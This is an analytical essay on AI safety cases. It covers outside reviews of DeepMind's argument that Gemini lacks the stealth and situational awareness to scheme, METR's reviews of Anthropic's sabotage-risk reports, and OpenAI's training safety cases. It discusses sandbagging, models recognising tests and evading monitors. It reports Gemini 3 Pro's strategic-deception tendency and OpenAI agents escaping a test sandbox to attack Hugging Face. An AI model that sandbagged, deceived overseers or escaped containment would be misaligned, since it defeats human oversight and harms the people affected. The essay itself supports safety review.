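DeepMind cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues to support its claim that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Cotra describes how a model might learn to deceive its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers judged that this supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't show how much. Ngo and colleagues agree that awareness helps a model deceive, but they also discuss failures that require none, such as a model that learns to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. DeepMind didn't mention these failures when it cited the paper.

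DeepMind cited three more works on how much awareness is needed. Two mainly measure situational awareness in language models and don't identify the level at which it becomes dangerous. The third connects a model's knowledge of itself to its actions, which is closer to what DeepMind needs, but the reviewers thought it only partly supported the threshold.

These gaps weaken the wide claim more than the narrow one. A model could hardly keep a plan secret without some awareness of its own situation, so the narrow claim that scheming requires such awareness is plausible even without a citation. But the other failures that Ngo and colleagues describe don't involve scheming and don't require any awareness.

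### Does a schemer need both abilities?

The most important logical objection in the review is that one ability might be enough for severe harm. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might do harm if its instructions happened to include the information it could not work out for itself. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might do harm openly if the people around it approved. If either is possible, premise 1 is false, and DeepMind cannot rule out severe harm by showing that a model lacks one of the abilities.

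The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that both are missing. The argument would then be:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs at least one of the two abilities.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

This is valid as well, but it reaches its conclusion in fewer situations.

| What the model has | DeepMind's argument | The repaired argument |
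|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | No severe harm | No severe harm |
| Stealth only | No severe harm | No conclusion |
| Awareness only | No severe harm | No conclusion |
| Both abilities | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The repaired argument also needs much better evidence. If a reader is 80% sure that Gemini lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness, and the two possibilities are independent, the reader can be 96% sure that at least one ability is missing but only 64% sure that both are.

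The doubts are unlikely to be independent, because of sandbagging. To fail the tests on purpose, Gemini would have to recognise them and hide what it could do, which takes some of both abilities. Both halves of premise 2 could then be false for the same reason. If all of the reader's doubt were about sandbagging, the 96% would fall to 80%. The "or" in DeepMind's premise therefore adds the least support in the case of sandbagging, which is one of the cases people worry about most.

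Whether DeepMind should accept the repair depends on which claim it wants to defend. If the claim is only about scheming, a model that does harm openly and with people's approval is not a counterexample, because it isn't scheming. The example of stealth without awareness is also doubtful, because a model that understands and uses the information in its instructions has some situational awareness, at least by the definition in DeepMind's later report. The example does show that a model needs less ability of its own when its surroundings provide more information. DeepMind could keep the "or" and address this by testing Gemini with the information, tools and memory it would have in use.

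The repair isn't enough to support the wide claim in DeepMind's diagram. The reviewers say that ordinary unreliability in a model could cause severe harm, and a model doesn't need stealth or awareness to be unreliable. Showing that Gemini had neither ability would therefore not establish that it could not cause severe harm. The reviewers also recommend either narrowing the top-level claim by specifying scheming and the setting, or adding arguments about the other kinds of harm. Narrowing it is the better solution, since DeepMind's evidence was only about scheming.

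The reviewers also cite guidance for the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation as a reason to prefer "and". The guidance discourages either-or steps because readers often need both sub-claims to be confident enough. That is good advice when the evidence for each sub-claim is weak, but it doesn't make an either-or step illogical.

### What the test results support

The reviewers rated how strongly the test results support each claim in premise 2, on a scale from strong, moderate or weak confirmation, through mixed or neutral evidence, to disconfirmation. Like a likelihood ratio, a rating describes how much the evidence favours a claim over its negation, not how probable the claim is. The reviewers gave no numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

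| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good proxy for the real ability | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

So the results moderately support claims about how Gemini performs on these tests, but only weakly support claims about what it could do in deployment. DeepMind's conclusion depends on the claims about deployment.

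The main problem with the situational awareness tests is that they are so alike. Nine of the eleven require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two each test something different, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Most also take place in a single session, so they can't detect awareness that builds up as a model remembers earlier work.

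Most of the support for DeepMind's claim about stealth comes from two of the five tests, in which the model has to cover up what it has done or get past an automated monitor. Failing the customer-support test is weaker support, because a model could fail it through bad planning. The remaining two tests measure other skills, such as persuasion, as much as stealth. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers treat the results of these two tests as nearly uninformative in one place and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. A reader can ignore uninformative results, but would have to weigh contrary evidence against the two tests that support the claim.

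The reviewers point out that Gemini may have failed the awareness tests because it gave up too easily or used its tools badly. This hardly matters for a decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because understanding its situation doesn't make a model more dangerous if it can't carry out a plan. But it matters a great deal for the next model, since developers are working to make models more persistent and better with tools. DeepMind limited its argument to immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers note that it didn't tie this limit to anything measurable.

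They also say that DeepMind mainly tested the bare model in isolation. That is a little unfair, because by their own account the model in the awareness tests works as an agent on a computer and can change files. But they are right that the tests leave out much of a real deployment, such as long-term memory and the people and programs that monitor the model.

The reviewers also ask too much when they list the lack of proof that Gemini didn't sandbag among the main gaps in the case, because no developer could supply such proof. But asking for evidence is fair, and the reviewers report that DeepMind used no technique to prevent or detect sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, published about six months before DeepMind's paper, at least called for training the model on worked examples.

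The ratings in the table are the informed opinions of two team members, who said that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence carefully but that its outputs were not directly useful. The reasons behind each rating are more valuable than the rating itself.

### A research paper or a deployment case?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision and found that it lacked, among other things, a list of hazards, a target for acceptable risk, a description of the whole system and an account of who could overrule a decision to release, though few research papers would contain any of these.

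Google DeepMind cited the argument in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the document that describes the model to its users, which suggests more than academic interest. But in September 2025, version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, called its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

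DeepMind had also raised many of the doubts itself. The reviewers list 20 defeaters in their check of the argument's logic and credit DeepMind with noting ten of them. These include most of the doubts about comparing AI with employees, the small number of people who took the stealth tests for comparison, and the possibility of sandbagging. The reviewers don't credit DeepMind with noting an eleventh, that it chose a pass mark arbitrarily, but they quote it describing its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

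The objections that the reviewers raised themselves include those about how broad the top-level claim is, the need for both abilities, the lack of expert consensus and the parts of a deployed system that the tests leave out. These are among the most serious on the list. Several concern the structure of the argument, where its authors may have been less likely to look for faults than in their tests.

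DeepMind called its defeaters important and said that the argument would nevertheless hold in the near future, but the reviewers found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. A list of open doubts is a good way to end a research paper, because other people can work on them, but in a deployment case somebody has to resolve each doubt or give reasons for accepting it as a residual doubt.

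### The same argument for Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1

DeepMind was still using the argument in November 2025, when its report on Gemini 3 Pro repeated premise 1 and gave new results from the same set of tests. The model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The report mentions five stealth challenges in one part and four in another, and gives the score out of four.

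Google DeepMind used the argument in that report to respond to a finding by outside testers that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It concluded that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But the company gave the argument as its reason not to worry about a finding in a model it was releasing, so it is fair to judge the argument by the standards for a deployment case.

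The reviewers had also warned that test results for one version of a model don't automatically apply to the next. Google DeepMind ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and said that the final version showed no material change in capability. That gives the missing reason to apply the results to the final version, but it is based on general measures of capability, which might not detect a change in stealth alone.

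The clearest evidence on 2026 models comes from Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). It reports results for the same two abilities and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details, so it relies on the same reasoning without restating it. Stealth had hardly changed, but situational awareness had improved, and the model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved. Because its results on the other challenges were uneven, DeepMind judged that it had not reached the alert threshold, the point at which the company examines more closely whether a model is becoming dangerous.

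This result complicates DeepMind's argument if the reviewers are right that nine of the eleven awareness tests measure one ability. Judging by their names, the three challenges that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are all among those nine. A model that almost always succeeds at three of them seems to have the ability, so its failures on the others would need a different explanation. But the nine tests may differ more than the reviewers thought, in which case the original evidence was better than they said. DeepMind could find out which explanation is right by examining why the model failed.

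In April 2026, Google DeepMind gave the reasoning a more formal role in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. This version defines a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control. DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of the framework's levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company published this version ten days before the date on the review. DeepMind had seen a draft of the review, but nothing in the framework shows whether the draft influenced the new version.

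The new level still requires both abilities, so a model with excellent situational awareness but poor stealth would remain below it. However, the stealth threshold is lower than in the 2025 argument. Premise 1 refers to top human-level stealth, whereas Google DeepMind now describes stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a definition it already used in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. A model can be much less stealthy than the most skilled people and still get around basic oversight. Test results that show only that a model is much less stealthy than those people don't support a claim that it is below the new level, so DeepMind needs a separate warrant for that claim.

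In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed version 3.1 as the newest framework and Gemini 3 Pro as the only model under its safety reports. If a later model reaches the level, Google DeepMind says it will assess the remaining risk periodically and may consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences against it. The company would then rely on trustworthiness and control arguments. Until then, each improvement in situational awareness makes the inability argument more dependent on the stealth tests, only two of which the reviewers found informative.

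## What outside reviewers do and what they have found

Safety engineers had procedures for reviewing safety cases well before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. In 2007, Tim Kelly, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation at the University of York, proposed a four-stage review procedure.

1. Understand the argument. The reviewer identifies the claims, the evidence and the steps between them.
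2. Check its form. The reviewer looks for faults in how the parts fit together, such as circular reasoning or a claim with nothing beneath it.
3. Check that it says enough. The reviewer looks for missing warrants, undefined terms and anything else without which nobody could judge the argument.
4. Criticise it. The reviewer looks for defeaters and decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the software company with the coding agent argues that the agent can't permanently destroy customer data, because the company backs up all its data and staff have tested the recovery procedure. At stage 1, the reviewer asks whether the company means that the agent can't delete data or that staff can restore whatever it deletes. The company means the second. At stage 2, the reviewer finds that the only evidence for the recovery test is a policy document that cites the safety case. At stage 3,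 she notices that nobody has written down how often the company makes backups, and she learns that it makes them every night. This gives her a defeater at stage 4, since staff can't restore anything that customers have entered since the last backup. If she had started with stage 4, she might have spent a week attacking the claim that the agent can't delete data, which the company never made.

The order also lets a reviewer send a bad case back early. The team that reviewed DeepMind's argument soon found that important information was missing. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case then and asked for what they needed. Instead, they worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, how serious the harm could be and what the whole system might look like.

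That took longer, but they recommend that reviewers do some of this work even when the developer has already done it. Reviewers who list the routes to harm before reading the developer's list can see what the developer left out, because reading that list first tends to make them think of the same things. The team applied the same rule among themselves, with each member reading DeepMind's paper alone and writing down concerns before the group discussed any.

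The six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days, on the review. That covered one round, in which they responded to a published argument. If DeepMind had answered and they had replied, the review would have taken more work. How long the review took may be a bigger problem than the amount of work. DeepMind meant its argument to cover successor models for only four months, so a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have finished with one month left. The reviewers leave open whether a faster review is possible and whether reviewers should get involved earlier in development.

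### Counter-cases

A list of defeaters shows a developer what may be wrong with each part of a safety case, but not whether the case as a whole survives. A counter-case is a structured argument, built by a reviewer, that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The DeepMind reviewers brainstormed several and developed the three most promising with claims, argument steps and evidence of their own. One was about the tests, one about human oversight, and one about the kind of evidence that DeepMind had used. In outline, the last of these runs:

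1. Evidence about a finished product can't by itself justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The developer also needs evidence about how it built the system and how it manages its staff.
2. DeepMind's case contains only evidence about the finished product.
3. Therefore DeepMind's case does not justify deploying the model.

The argument is valid, so DeepMind would have to say which premise it rejects. The reviewers support premise 1 by pointing to the aviation, car, nuclear and medical device industries, none of which relies on product tests alone. DeepMind could reply that those industries set their rules for products with designs that engineers understand, or that its paper was never meant to justify a deployment by itself. Either reply would move the discussion forward, while a reply to a vaguer objection, such as "we have concerns about your evidence", might not.

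This counter-case would work against most published AI safety cases, so it is mainly a criticism of the field. The counter-case about oversight is more specific to DeepMind's argument, which compares models with employees. The reviewers argue that people who supervise an AI system may trust it too readily, get used to ignoring alerts, run short of time or be swayed by what the model writes. A developer could answer much of this with good records of how its staff handle alerts, or learn from the criticism what to collect if it has no such records.

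A counter-case is easier to build than a safety case because the developer bears the burden of proof. The DeepMind reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and reviewers with that aim can be as biased as the developer. The developer should be able to challenge the warrants in a counter-case, just as reviewers can challenge those in a safety case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

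The DeepMind reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. METR, a Californian research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk. Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that the sabotage risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself outside the company. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

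According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 did not need stricter safeguards for autonomy. The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key employees, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

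METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly criticized the claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. Anthropic had not said how complex a task had to be for the claim to hold, and METR thought it failed for simple reasoning, such as noticing that a task is a test. A model might also act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating in its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, and did not think it would create much risk in a model as limited as Opus 4.

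Several of METR's smaller objections were about evidence that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that the model would be bad at carrying out complex plans. METR replied that a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Greenwell and colleagues found this mismatch between evidence and claim more often than any other error in the three safety arguments they reviewed.

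An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contains nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the difference comes from changes Anthropic made to its report. For example, at METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had given the reviewers an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4, and it added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed. Anthropic also settled some issues by explaining things to METR in person or in writing, and METR raised a few new ones. The fall from 23 issues to 12 therefore doesn't measure how much the published argument improved.

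### Accepting the conclusion and faulting the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted. It thought the redactions were reasonable on balance, but would have labelled one differently.

METR rates each of Anthropic's claims on whether the reasoning is good enough, whether Anthropic has supplied enough information, and whether METR agrees. It found the information sufficient for every claim in the table.

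| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe that its misaligned actions substantially enable is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
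| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR rated 15 claims and found significant issues in the reasoning for seven of them. It still agreed with two of those seven and mostly agreed with another four. Someone who read only METR's views on whether the claims were true would find a single "uncertain" and might think that the review had found almost no problems with the argument.

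In its alignment assessment, Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and found none, and METR accepts that. But this result is good evidence only if the assessment would have found such goals had they existed. METR is unsure of this because it expects models to recognise artificial test scenarios, and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere.

METR also objected to how Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 wasn't too capable. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not trust to catch a worrying new ability. Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks. It also had not said what kind or amount of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals.

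METR could agree with the overall conclusion because it had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself and read research by other people. It also says that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident. Those are reasonable grounds for believing the risk was low in March 2026, but Anthropic could not have relied on weeks of public use when it decided to release the model. A reviewer who is asked whether a company was right to release a model has to leave out evidence that became available only because of the release.

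A reviewer can accept a safety case's conclusion for reasons that aren't in the safety case, in which case her agreement is evidence for the conclusion but not for the argument. This matters most when a developer reuses the argument for its next model. METR's own measurements and the weeks without an incident were about Opus 4.6, so they aren't automatically evidence about the next model, but the next report will probably include the survey and the alignment assessment again, with the same faults.

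Some of METR's ratings also depend on information that other readers don't have. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those tasks. METR then downgraded an issue from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic said that a test of how well Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Both reactions make sense, but outsiders can check the reasoning only as far as METR has described it. METR mostly had to trust that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

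Readers also need to check which version of a document a reviewer has approved. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the report as it stood on 11 February and of a version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the content of the March version, and said it would update its review if the published changes materially affected its opinions. Until Anthropic made those changes, the more recent review covered a document the public couldn't read.

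METR did this again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes into account changes that it expected Anthropic to make to a broader risk report from February. METR again criticised the use of survey evidence, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself. The report and the review cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither supports any claim about the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

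### Do competent reviewers agree?

METR gives one rating for each claim, so readers can't see any disagreement among its staff. An equally competent second team might have rated the same claims differently. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers, for example, initially listed mostly different fallacies.

Reviewers who find different flaws may still reach the same verdict, so the two kinds of agreement need separate measurements. Simply counting how often reviewers reach the same verdict can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of the safety cases they see, and do so at random. They will both approve 81% of the cases and both reject 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without having read a word. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

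κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 84% of cases, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

An experiment with scientific papers gives some idea of how often safety reviewers might disagree. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee was meant to accept about 22.5% of its papers, and two committees doing that at random would have disagreed about 35% of the time. This gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.26. Safety reviewers may agree more often,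 because they don't have a limited number of places to fill and can spend months on one argument, but they may also agree less often, because there are few agreed standards for AI safety cases.

A review team can measure its own agreement with little effort. Its members can write down their concerns and verdicts separately before they meet, as the DeepMind reviewers did with their concerns, and then someone can compare the lists and publish the result. Two reviews from different organisations are more informative, provided that neither has seen the other's work. METR had read a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team in both 2025 and 2026, so any agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if METR had not seen the draft.

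### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A good review is of little use if the person deciding on the release doesn't understand it. In the past, people who wrote a good safety case usually came to understand the system by writing it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is no longer a safe assumption, because companies are in a hurry and can have AI write the documents. It proposes assessing understanding separately, in two parts.

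The first is a document called the Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its authors have to show four things:

- The argument holds together. This is mostly the job of an ordinary safety case.
- The argument is tied to evidence and fact.
- Its simplifications are close enough to the truth. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Barrett and colleagues call these "felicitous falsehoods". For instance, an engineer might treat all the people who check an AI agent's code as equally careful, which is false but may do no harm.
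- It fits what people outside the project know, or its authors can explain why it doesn't.

The other part is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. It covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the decision is framed as it is. The decision-maker has to be able to explain each subject, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 combinations to test. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand, says whether it matters, and treats any unease as a reason to look for a defeater.

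Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write code for the robots, and the worry is that the agent might be scheming. They could reuse DeepMind's argument about Gemini, along with the outside review of it. As they developed the part about checking the agent's code, they withdrew an inherited warrant about oversight and revised the list of defeaters to match.

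They then raised three challenges to the claim that the company could take the agent out of service in time. The company might respond too slowly after detecting a problem. The agent might become more capable during the period that the claim covers. And some code written by the agent might already be in robots that customers have bought. The last challenge is the most serious, because switching off the agent does not remove the code it has already written. The company would also need a way to update or stop the robots, which would mean changing the system and not just the argument.

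The main finding was that looking for this kind of understanding led to changes in the decision, the system and the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues also applied the method to the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to test it under much greater uncertainty. They concluded that they could still look for simplifications and ask what the argument was tied to, although the support was more theoretical.

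The method's inventors ran these trials themselves and had studied DeepMind's argument before, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet. The tests of prediction look the most useful. An examiner could tell an executive that the monitoring system will be down for a day, ask which claims in the safety case would fail, and compare the answer with the engineers' answer. Bluffing through that is much harder than repeating a summary. But somebody would need the authority to tell an executive that she had failed, and an executive who passed could still approve a dangerous release.

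### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases from the use and release of models to their training. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

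OpenAI's guidelines cover three subjects: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set the level of recognition that blocks further progress. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do. Both measures would help a reviewer, because tracking test recognition addresses a common defeater and tamper-proof records protect the evidence. The guidelines don't cover how a model is used inside or outside the company.

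According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI's principles also say that several senior managers should review the safety case. Each should be able to veto the training run. The reviewers might include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under the principles, the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

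Giving each reviewer a veto is better than a majority vote for stopping bad runs, because one reviewer who spots a serious flaw can block the run. The gain depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each of four managers independently has a 50% chance of vetoing a bad run, the chance that at least one will veto it is 94%. If three of them always follow the fourth, the chief scientist, the chance is only 50%. Some of these managers also want the run to go ahead because it is their project. They are not outside reviewers, even if being held responsible for accidents gives them a reason to be careful.

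By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it had already introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The paper doesn't explain how the new safety cases meet the standard that OpenAI had called aspirational seven weeks earlier. To judge whether they do, an outsider would need to see at least one safety case, including its top-level claim, its warrants and the doubts that the managers accepted.

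OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggest basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and the duty would mean little unless someone had the power to reject a company's proof.

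### When a justification stops holding

A safety case that was adequate when reviewed can later become inadequate even if its text hasn't changed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, addresses this. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to justify, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company's account of how it manages the risks that the Act and a Californian law cover.

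A useful condition under this duty names something observable and connects it to a particular claim. For instance, a developer might write that its inability argument fails if the model completes more than one in ten of a stated set of tasks. A vague condition such as "if the model's capabilities increase substantially" could satisfy the wording of the duty without helping anyone.

In 2025, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed the claims that must stay true for the assessment to apply to later models. METR thought the list should also have included the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. If a developer with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's did so, the argument that Claude couldn't sabotage research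 at other companies would be much weaker. Testing the model again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model wouldn't have changed.

Events can undermine a premise of a safety argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says this showed why it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in an isolated environment, to contain a very capable model. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most of the settings where people use them. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting its safety rules.

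Those are changes to safeguards and company rules, and revising a published risk report is a separate job. The attack is a defeater for any safety case that assumes a sandbox will contain a similarly capable model. Anyone who wrote such a case should find every claim that relies on the sandbox and work out whether the top-level claim still holds without it. The attack doesn't refute METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6, which is a different company's model.

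Suppose a developer assumes that a model would escape its sandbox in one of every 100 attempts, and that monitoring would miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed. If the developer then learns that the model can escape whenever it tries, that rises to one attempt in 20, which is 100 times as many. Better monitoring might bring the risk back down, but the developer would need new evidence to show that, because the old safety case didn't require the monitoring to be that good.
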